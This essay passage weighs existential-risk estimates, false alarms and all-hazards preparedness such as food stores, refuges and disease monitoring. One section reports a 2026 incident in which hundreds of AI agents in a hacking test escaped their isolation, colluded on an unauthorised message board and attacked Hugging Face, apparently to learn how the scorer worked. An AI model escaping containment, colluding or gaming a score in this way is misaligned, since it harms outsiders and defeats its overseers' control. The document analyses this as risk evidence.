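The boy's 5% estimate was consistent with the first two days, since there was about a 90% chance that both alarms would be false. But the parable is a little unfair to the villagers, who would have to respond to 20 such alarms on average to meet one wolf. Whether they should keep responding depends on how much of a burden that is compared with the harm a wolf would do.

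Grace has worked out the simplest version of this sum. If answering an alarm costs C, a wolf would cause a loss of L, and the chance of a wolf is p, then answering is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

If the loss is 100 times the cost, p has to be above 1 in 100, so up to 99 false alarms are acceptable for every real wolf. She adds that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now use "crying wolf" against anyone who was honestly worried about something that turned out fine.

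Her calculation is correct, and it shows why a single false alarm is no disgrace. But a village that answers 99 false alarms for every real one only breaks even. The calculation also assumes that answering always saves the flock. If the villagers drive off only half the wolves, they break even at 49 false alarms.

False alarms matter even more when the response is expensive. Suppose a government could prevent a $1,000 trillion disaster with a $10 trillion measure. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but a dozen false alarms would cost about as much as the world produces in a year, and governments would stop heeding the warnings. Some responses also create new dangers. Halting AI research, for example, might delay useful medicines or let a less careful developer take the lead.

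The ratio is open to abuse when the hazard is extinction. If someone counts every person who might ever live, the loss L becomes so large that the calculation would justify any number of alarms about anything. Anyone who raises an alarm therefore has to give reasons for the probability p as well as for L.

Lowering the cost of the response often helps more than arguing about either number. Counter-terrorism officials use alert levels, each with a response agreed in advance, so an unlikely threat might lead only to closer monitoring. A measure that costs a tenth as much is worth taking against a threat that is a tenth as likely, as long as it works equally well.

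### What tornado warnings do to trust

Grace's calculation treats each alarm separately. If people who respond to a false alarm are less likely to respond to the next alarm, the calculation leaves out some of the harm false alarms do. American tornado warnings are a good way to check for this effect because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three in four are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most worrying result because it is based on casualties rather than on what people tell interviewers, although places with many false alarms could differ in other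 ways that the comparison missed.

Surveys disagree about the behaviour that might explain it. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but did not think their warnings were less accurate than other people's. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people who believed warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond.

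Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and how its residents responded to warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because they paid more attention to warnings.

Laboratory work suggests that giving the probability of a hazard, such as 5%, can limit the damage done by false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They had a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, which sometimes recommended salt when the roads would not freeze. Making these false alarms slightly rarer hardly changed how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of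 freezing to the forecast improved both their compliance and their decisions. The result may not carry over to AI, because deciding what to do about AI is much harder than deciding whether to salt imaginary roads.

False alarms probably do reduce trust in tornado warnings, but only modestly, and the effect could be larger for existential risks. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes exist, and a false alarm often comes with a frightening storm that explains the warning. Nobody has seen an existential catastrophe, and people have to wait far longer to find out whether a warning was right. Landau-Taylor's impression in Palladium is that the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted it.

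A small loss of trust can greatly change the result of Grace's calculation. Suppose a false alarm makes villagers five percentage points less likely to answer a later alarm that has a 50% chance of being real. The expected extra loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100C, or 2.5C. That brings the total loss from the first alarm to 3.5C, so it is worth raising only if the chance of a wolf is above 3.5%. The acceptable number of false alarms for each real one falls from 99 to about 28.

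The examples offered don't fully support the common accusation that AI researchers have already lost credibility by raising false alarms. The most common example is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay the release of its language model GPT-2. The company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, but it didn't predict extinction. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, came closer to a false alarm in 2023. It proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10^23 computing operations, which it thought might pose an existential risk if their goals were badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above that limit, and no disaster had followed. Proposing regulation is different from predicting disaster without it, but the public can't be expected to keep track of the difference when the threshold is that low.

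### Why the highest estimates tend to shrink

People who examine alarming estimates often find them too high, and there is a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose ten hazards each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will usually be about 30 times too high, making that hazard look like a 3% risk. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies the idea to rankings such as Ord's.

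The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average. If real differences between hazards are about as large as the errors, an estimate 100 times the typical figure should come down to about 10 times that figure. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so if nuclear war is a typical hazard, this correction would lower his estimate for AI from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. But nobody knows how large the errors are, and an assessor who has already allowed for them shouldn't correct for them again.

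The curse also explains why the lowest estimates tend to rise when examined, as some of the low risk estimates for particle accelerators did. Critics spend more time on the high estimates, but these do not always fall. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, roughly doubled.

Climate change is the clearest case of an estimated risk shrinking. *Climate change and longtermism*, a report by John Halstead, explains that current policies once seemed likely to lead to about 4°C of warming, with a more than 10% chance of 6°C. The most likely figure is now about 2.7°C, and the chance of 6°C is well below 1%. Part of the fall came from lower expected emissions, which warnings helped bring about, so it would be strange to count that part as proof that the warnings were exaggerated.

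### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many published estimates of existential risk are far too high, and he used Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change as his first case study. Ord had looked for ways warming could end humanity and had not found a convincing one, so Thorstad asks what supports the figure. Halstead modeled the risk of direct extinction from warming and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000.

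One reply is that these numbers measure different things. A commenter in *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* warns against confusing existential risk with extinction. The same discussion mentions a study in which Richards and colleagues estimate that about 6 billion people would starve to death if warming somehow reached 8°C to 12°C by 2100. About two billion people would be left, and whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether they recovered. Another participant thinks the estimated toll is much too high because the study assumed farmers would not move to new land. The difference between existential risk and extinction explains why Ord's figure should be higher than Halstead's, but it doesn't show that the gap should be a hundredfold.

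Thorstad's disagreement over AI is larger. When Carlsmith asked other researchers to review his report, Thorstad gave the catastrophe it describes a probability of 0.00002%. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, gave 3.5%, and Nate Soares gave more than 77%. All three reviewed the same argument, so close examination doesn't lower everyone's estimate.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, adds a more surprising criticism, that high estimates tend to weaken the case for reducing existential risk. In the simplest version of his model, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is

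v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 every century, humanity could expect to survive only five more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f has an expected gain of f × r × v/r, or f × v, where r is the risk per century and v is the value of a century. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, however large the risk is. If people instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is smaller when the risk is high, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Exaggerating the risk to make the future seem more worth protecting is therefore a mistake.

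Ord's answer is that the risk won't stay the same. He believes humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer afterwards. Even a small chance of this changes the result. If there is a 1% chance that survivors of this century go on to live for another million centuries, removing a tenth of a 1 in 6 risk is worth

0.1 × 1/6 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 167 centuries.

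*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the case for reducing existential risk, which often starts from the possibility of 10^52 future lives. These replies support the value of survival if the danger is temporary, but they don't show that Ord's estimate of the danger is right.

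### Fodor's estimates

James Fodor made his own estimates of Ord's two largest named risks in a critical response to *The Precipice*. For an engineered pandemic, he gave a 1% chance that a germ capable of killing everyone is possible at all, since it would have to combine extreme deadliness with easy, unnoticed spread in every climate. He gave a 10% chance that people could make it within a century, a 20% chance that someone would make and release it, and a 10% chance each that quarantines and medicine would fail. The product is

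0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000.

Ord's 1 in 30 is about 17,000 times higher. He meant his figures to show the right order of magnitude, but the two estimates differ by four orders of magnitude, so at least one of the two men is wrong by more than either would accept.

Fodor intended his steps to be easier to criticise than Ord's single number, and they are. His last two figures look too low. A germ that meets his first condition spreads before anyone notices it, so quarantines and medicine would both be more likely to fail than usual. Raising both figures to 50% multiplies the total by 25, to 1 in 20,000. Fodor also estimated only the risk of extinction, while Ord included a permanent collapse. And if there is even a 1% chance that Fodor's argument is unsound and Ord's figure is right, the risk is about 1 in 3,000. Both results are still far below Ord's 1 in 30,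 and Ord has not published steps that would show where the rest of the gap comes from.

Fodor gave a 50% chance that AI systems able to outperform people at essentially everything will arrive within a century. He then gave a 10% chance to each of three further conditions: that these systems gain enough power to take over, that they have a reason to do so, and that they keep control permanently or kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, which is 1/200 of Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. Fodor argued mainly that power depends on cooperation, loyalty and existing institutions as well as on intelligence.

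Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with his own figures for the same four steps:

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.012, or about 1%.

He gave the second step only 5% because he expected many AI systems to exist, with no single one able to dominate. But many systems might take over by working together, so he combined the second and third steps into one and gave it 10%:

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

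Shah's views about AI were the same in both calculations. The first covered one route to a takeover, and the second also covered the one he thought more likely. Most of the difference between his estimate and Fodor's comes from adding that route and from the last step, where Fodor thought an AI that took over might later change its goals and give up control of humanity. Shah put the chance of that below 1%.

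Fodor's critique shows that others can't reproduce Ord's figure for AI, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Fodor's estimate of 0.05% is five times the 1-in-10,000 threshold at which the finance minister's $1 billion safeguard was worth buying.

### Predictions that people can check sooner

One part of this argument has already been tested. One of Fodor's reasons for doubting that current methods would lead to general AI was that game-playing systems relied on a clear measure of success, such as a score. Shah bet that within five years systems would work well without such a measure. In March 2023, about two and a half years later, he added a note that ChatGPT had shown this. Someone who had relied on Fodor's doubts should have raised the first of his four figures. Even raising it to 100% would only double his total, because the other three concern what such systems would do.

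Evidence about behaviour is rarer and matters more. People who worry about AI predict that systems will pursue whatever their developers measure, even when the developers wanted something else. They also predict that systems will get around restrictions, that copies will cooperate, and that developers may be slow to notice.

An incident in July 2026 bears on all of these predictions. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and it believed they were isolated from one another and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.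 METR thought the agents were trying more to learn how the test's scorer worked than to steal the answers. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

This is good evidence that AI agents can escape an enclosure their developers trust, cooperate in large numbers, and harm outsiders in pursuit of a score. Before 2026, a sceptic could reasonably have called each of these speculative.

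The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so they were using the skill being tested on a target outside the test's limits. The 700 agents were also similar and read the same messages, so their behavior is closer to one piece of evidence than to 700. Suppose a reader gave a 10% chance to the view that advanced agents will generally seek power in ways developers can't control. If the reader thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if that view is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, the 10% rises to 25%. A reader who thinks the incident was equally likely either way should stay at 10%.

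Either reader still has to consider the later steps. In Carlsmith's chain, deployed systems have to cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and then nearly all of humanity has to lose power permanently. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less damage than that. If Carlsmith raised the damage premise from 65% to 80% in response, his original total would go from 5.1% to 6.3%. OpenAI also regained control, which is mildly reassuring about the systems of 2026 but is little evidence about more capable ones.

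Breaking into a company also does not show that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said evidence of these abilities would raise their estimate.

A better test would be whether such incidents become rarer as developers improve their safeguards, or continue and become harder to detect. Sceptics and those who warn of the risk could each publish a probability for each outcome now, with a date and an agreed definition of an incident. Few did so before July 2026, so each side could say afterwards that the attack was roughly what it had expected.

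## Protection that does not depend on knowing the hazard

A government can store grain without deciding who is right about any of these probabilities. The grain would feed people after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease. It would also feed them after a disaster nobody has imagined, if it ruined the harvest but spared the stores. Planners who work this way prepare for an effect, such as a year without crops, so they don't need a complete list of causes.

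### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort protection by the stage at which it works. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. A hazard has to get past all three layers, so the chance that it causes extinction is

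p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose a new technology has a deadly side effect that nobody foresaw. Nobody tried to prevent it, so c is 100%. If g is 20% and e is 5%,

p = 1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

An emergency service that halves g to 10% lowers the total to 0.5%. Food stockpiles that halve e to 2.5% also lower it to 0.5%. The two together lower it to 0.25%.

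A measure that halved g or e for every unforeseen hazard would also halve the residual, whatever its starting value. This would remove about 1.7 percentage points of risk from Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, but only 0.05 from Pamlin and Armstrong's 1 in 1,000. Planners can therefore compare measures without estimating the hazard's probability, but they need a rough estimate to decide how much to spend.

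Since halving any of the three figures halves the overall risk, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to find the one they can halve the most times with their budget. Suppose the first halving of g (through response) or e (through resilience) costs $1 billion, and each further halving of the same figure costs twice as much as the last. Spending $7 billion on response alone buys three halvings and cuts the risk to an eighth. Spending $3 billion on response and $3 billion on resilience buys two halvings of each and cuts the risk to a sixteenth. A large budget is therefore usually best spread across all three layers. Large asteroids are an exception. Once one has hit, hardly anything can stop the damage from becoming global, so governments would do better to spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

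This advice treats extinction as the only harm that matters. Someone who also wants to save lives in smaller disasters has a reason to favour prevention and response, because resilience in this sense helps only after a disaster has become global.

Prevention can also help against an unforeseen hazard. Strict safety habits in a laboratory will stop some accidents that nobody predicted, so the example with c at 100% is the worst case.

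One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In 1977 a bomb at an airport on Gran Canaria killed nobody but forced airliners to divert to Tenerife, where parked planes blocked the usual route to the runway. Two jumbo jets then collided on the runway, killing 583 people in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The review *Extinction of the human species* applies the same reasoning to whole civilisations. A world that avoids nuclear war and severe pandemics will have more money, better institutions and more trust between countries when a new danger appears.

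### Starting from weaknesses

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas share Cremer and Kemp's view that researchers pay too much attention to hazards. They describe existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. If the hazard is a new crop disease, the vulnerability might be that most people depend on a few staple crops, and the exposure might be that farmers grow the same varieties on every continent. Nobody can calculate this product, because vulnerability and exposure have no units, but it is a reminder that reducing any of the three helps.

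They group vulnerabilities by how people came to have them:

- by being human, such as the need for food, water and air
- by failing to act, such as never building refuges
- by acting carelessly, such as running a whole country on one centralised electricity grid
- by choice, such as keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false

The best argument for starting from vulnerabilities is that people's basic needs are few and change slowly, whereas each new technology can add to the ways those needs might go unmet. A list of vulnerabilities can still be incomplete, just like a list of hazards. But an assessor in 1930 who could not have named nuclear winter could have learned from any farmer what happens when two harvests in a row fail. The approach has also reached official bodies. *What could go wrong?*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, describes a 2023 report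 in which the UN's disaster-risk office looked for hazards that could become global catastrophes by combining with existing vulnerabilities and exposures.

### Food when crops fail

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could put enough soot into the air to starve more than five billion people. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive. An adult who lives on grain alone needs about 220 kg a year, so eight billion people would need roughly 1.8 billion tonnes a year. The world's current stocks would last about six months. At $250 a tonne, five years' supply would cost about $2.2 trillion, excluding storage, and buying it quickly would raise food prices for the poor.

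In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed the cheaper approach of preparing ways to make food with little or no sunlight and expanding them once a disaster begins. Seaweed is one candidate because it grows quickly in dim light. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Florian Jehn and colleagues simulated seaweed growth in the tropical oceans during a nuclear winter. They found that within 9 to 14 months, farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs. Much of the seaweed would have to be fed to animals or turned into fuel, because eating a lot of it gives people too much iodine. The main limit on production was how fast people could build the farms.

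Some bacteria need no sunlight and can grow in tanks on natural gas, or on hydrogen made from water and electricity. In 2024, the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a hydrogen-based factory that can make about 160 tonnes of protein-rich powder a year. If the powder is 65% protein and a person needs 50 grams of protein a day, the factory could meet the protein needs of about 5,700 people, roughly a thousandth of Finland's population.

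Electricity is another limit. If a fifth of the energy a factory uses ends up in the food, feeding one person takes about 12 kilowatt-hours a day. Feeding eight billion people would take about 36,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than the world now generates. Factories could therefore replace only part of a lost harvest. Stored grain would still have to feed people during the first year, and the estimates for seaweed assume that ships, rope and cooperation between countries survive the war.

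### Refuges and disease monitoring

In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, where officials let the passengers land. More than a fifth of the population died. The governor of American Samoa, less than 100 miles away, closed his harbours to infected ships, and nobody there died of the disease. His quarantine did not depend on knowing what caused influenza; scientists did not isolate the human virus until 1933.

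Islands would not be safe from every hazard. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would cope with seven hazards, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, and finds that none would do well against all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but even it would need foreign trade. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government help most often, but they can conflict. For example, an island that closes its borders against a disease may run out of imported fuel or medicine.

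A purpose-built refuge could in principle protect people anywhere. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are always occupied, since a disease with a long incubation period could infect everyone before anyone knew to go inside. Nick Beckstead doubts that new refuges would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already give humanity some of the same protection. A refuge also helps only if the people inside survive a disaster that kills everyone else. If nine in ten such disasters would kill them too, building the refuge lowers e by only a tenth.

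Disease monitoring strengthens the response layer. An ordinary test detects one known microbe, but in pathogen-neutral monitoring a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or fluid from a patient's lungs, and looks for anything new or quickly becoming more common. Researchers in China identified the virus that causes Covid-19 this way, in a sample from a man admitted to hospital in Wuhan on 26 December 2019, and published its genome about two weeks later. But his doctors already knew that something was wrong, whereas routine monitoring would have to find a new disease before anyone noticed a cluster of patients.

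The benefit of early warning could be large. If infections double every four days, a warning 20 days earlier lets the response begin five doublings sooner, when 1/32 as many people are infected. But each further gain in time is more expensive than the last. A laboratory that reads ten times as much genetic material can detect a virus when it is a tenth as common, which is about 3.3 doublings, or 13 days, sooner. Another 13 days would require another tenfold increase. The warning also helps only if the government acts on it, and three weeks of debate would cancel a 20-day gain.

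### Robust decision making

Planners can't afford every measure, and for unforeseen hazards they have no reliable probabilities to help them choose. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes a way to choose without such probabilities, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan, whereas planners usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan for it. The analysts test their plan in many simulated futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the plan. They repeat this until the remaining failures are ones that people accept or can't afford to prevent.

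Take an invented country that stores one year's supply of food. The analysts vary three things:

- how much of each harvest fails: 25%, 50%, 75% or all of it
- how long this lasts: one, two, three or four years
- whether foreign trade stops, or continues and replaces half of the lost harvest

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 futures, and the plan fails whenever the total shortfall exceeds the reserve. For example, if 75% of the harvest fails for two years and trade stops, the country lacks 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 years of food, so the reserve runs out.

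The plan fails in 12 of the 32 futures. In all 12, at least half of the harvest fails for at least two years. The analysts might therefore add seaweed farms and factories that can supply half of the country's food from the second year onwards, or double the reserve.

| Plan | Futures in which it fails |
|---|---|
| One-year reserve | 12 |
| Two-year reserve | 4 |
| One-year reserve and new food sources | 5 |
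| One-year reserve and new food sources that need imported parts | 8 |

The last row shows why analysts also test the revised plan. If the farms can't run without imported parts, they are useless whenever trade stops, so the country should stockpile the parts. With that change, the new food sources do almost as well as a second year of grain, and the choice between them depends on cost.

Nobody has estimated how likely each future is, so four failures out of 32 doesn't mean a 12.5% chance of failure. The futures also have no named causes, so the test covers any unforeseen hazard that destroys harvests or stops trade. It doesn't cover anything the analysts forgot to vary. If they never consider sabotage, they won't learn that an enemy could burn the grain, even if they run a million futures.

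Water managers have used the method for real decisions. RAND analysts used it to test the long-term plan of a utility in southern California and found that the plan did worst when rainfall dropped sharply, less water soaked into the ground and imported supplies shrank. The utility did not have to agree on how likely those conditions were to see that saving more water would help in them.

### Where general protection fails

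Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a catastrophe in which a person or machine deliberately tries to reach every survivor. Unlike a volcano, an enemy can seek out grain stores and refuges, or design a disease to avoid detection. In the earlier example, e was 5%. If such an adversary raises it to 80%, the total goes from 1% to 16%, and the food stores may make little difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples include an AI agent that kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals. Ord gives AI the largest share of the risk in his table, so a government that only stored food and built refuges would leave much of the danger he describes unaddressed.

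Some hazards, such as a collapse of empty space (vacuum decay), would destroy every refuge on Earth. Liu and colleagues accept that reducing vulnerability does little against hazards on that scale, which people can only deal with at the source. Stored food would not prevent a permanent world dictatorship either, and might even help it last.

Mirror life is a harder test of these measures because it is a recent example of the kind of hazard they are meant for. Food grown in sealed tanks would help if mirror bacteria killed crops. But the enzymes in standard sequencing methods can't read mirror-image DNA, so "pathogen-neutral" monitoring, which is meant to find any pathogen, would probably miss mirror bacteria and detect only pathogens with ordinary DNA or RNA. People in a refuge might also be unable to leave, since the bacteria could remain in the soil and water indefinitely.

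General measures can also create new dangers. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance might catch someone making a dangerous virus, but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could limit global warming, but temperatures would rise fast if a war interrupted the supply. Leaders with good bunkers might take more risks in a nuclear crisis. A visible purchase, such as a vaccine factory, may let politicians claim they have solved the problem and put off harder changes.

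Few of these objections apply to food stores or early detection of disease, which also help in ordinary famines and epidemics, so there is good reason to start with them. However, "general" is too strong a word for measures that work against many natural disasters and accidents but much less well against an intelligent opponent.

### What governments have adopted

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 has one part that depends on naming hazards and another that doesn't. The first requires a report on global catastrophic and existential risk by 23 December 2023 and every ten years after that. The report must include a comprehensive list of threats, even very unlikely ones, but the law doesn't require a separate allowance for threats missing from the list. RAND's assessment came out ten months after the first deadline. On the law's timetable, a hazard discovered next year might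 not appear in an official report until 2033.

The second part is a plan for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, whatever the cause. It must be based on the assumption that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, state and local governments have largely stopped working, and the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unavailable. This is close to what Liu and colleagues recommend, because it specifies what has failed without specifying the hazard.

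The Act is weaker on enforcement. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the original bill would have created a committee of several agencies to do the work. Under the final version, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) only have to coordinate with other agencies. The Act also sets no deadline for the plan. FEMA must test the plan in an exercise within a year of adopting it, and Congress must get a report within a year of the exercise, but neither deadline applies until the plan exists. FEMA also keeps some of its operational plans secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check its progress.

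Federal policy has since moved the other way. A March 2025 executive order, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, called for a review of preparedness policies to move away from an "all-hazards" approach, and for a National Risk Register. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* followed in June 2026. According to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), the strategy shifts attention from preparing for every possible threat to the risks that officials consider most significant. This could save money on known hazards, but it leaves no resources for unforeseen ones unless officials set some aside.

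The administration also wants states to do more. In May 2026, a council advising the president proposed raising the damage threshold for federal disaster aid by more than 50%, as WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports. States that built up their own reserves in response would be more resilient. However, a FEMA report quoted in Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'* found that state disaster agencies are typically short of staff and money. Giving them more to do is also poor preparation for the situation the Act addresses, in which state governments have broken down. The president can't repeal an Act of Congress by executive order, so the duty to write the plan remains.

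Finland has prepared for longer and more concretely, mainly because of the risk of war with Russia. Its interior ministry counts about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people. The law requires builders to include a shelter in most large new buildings, and many shelters are used as car parks, sports halls or swimming pools in peacetime. A state agency also stores fuel, medical supplies and at least six months' supply of grain. These shelters and stocks would help in many emergencies that nobody has planned for. But the shelters are for short stays during an attack, and six months of grain would run out early in a nuclear winter that lasted several years.
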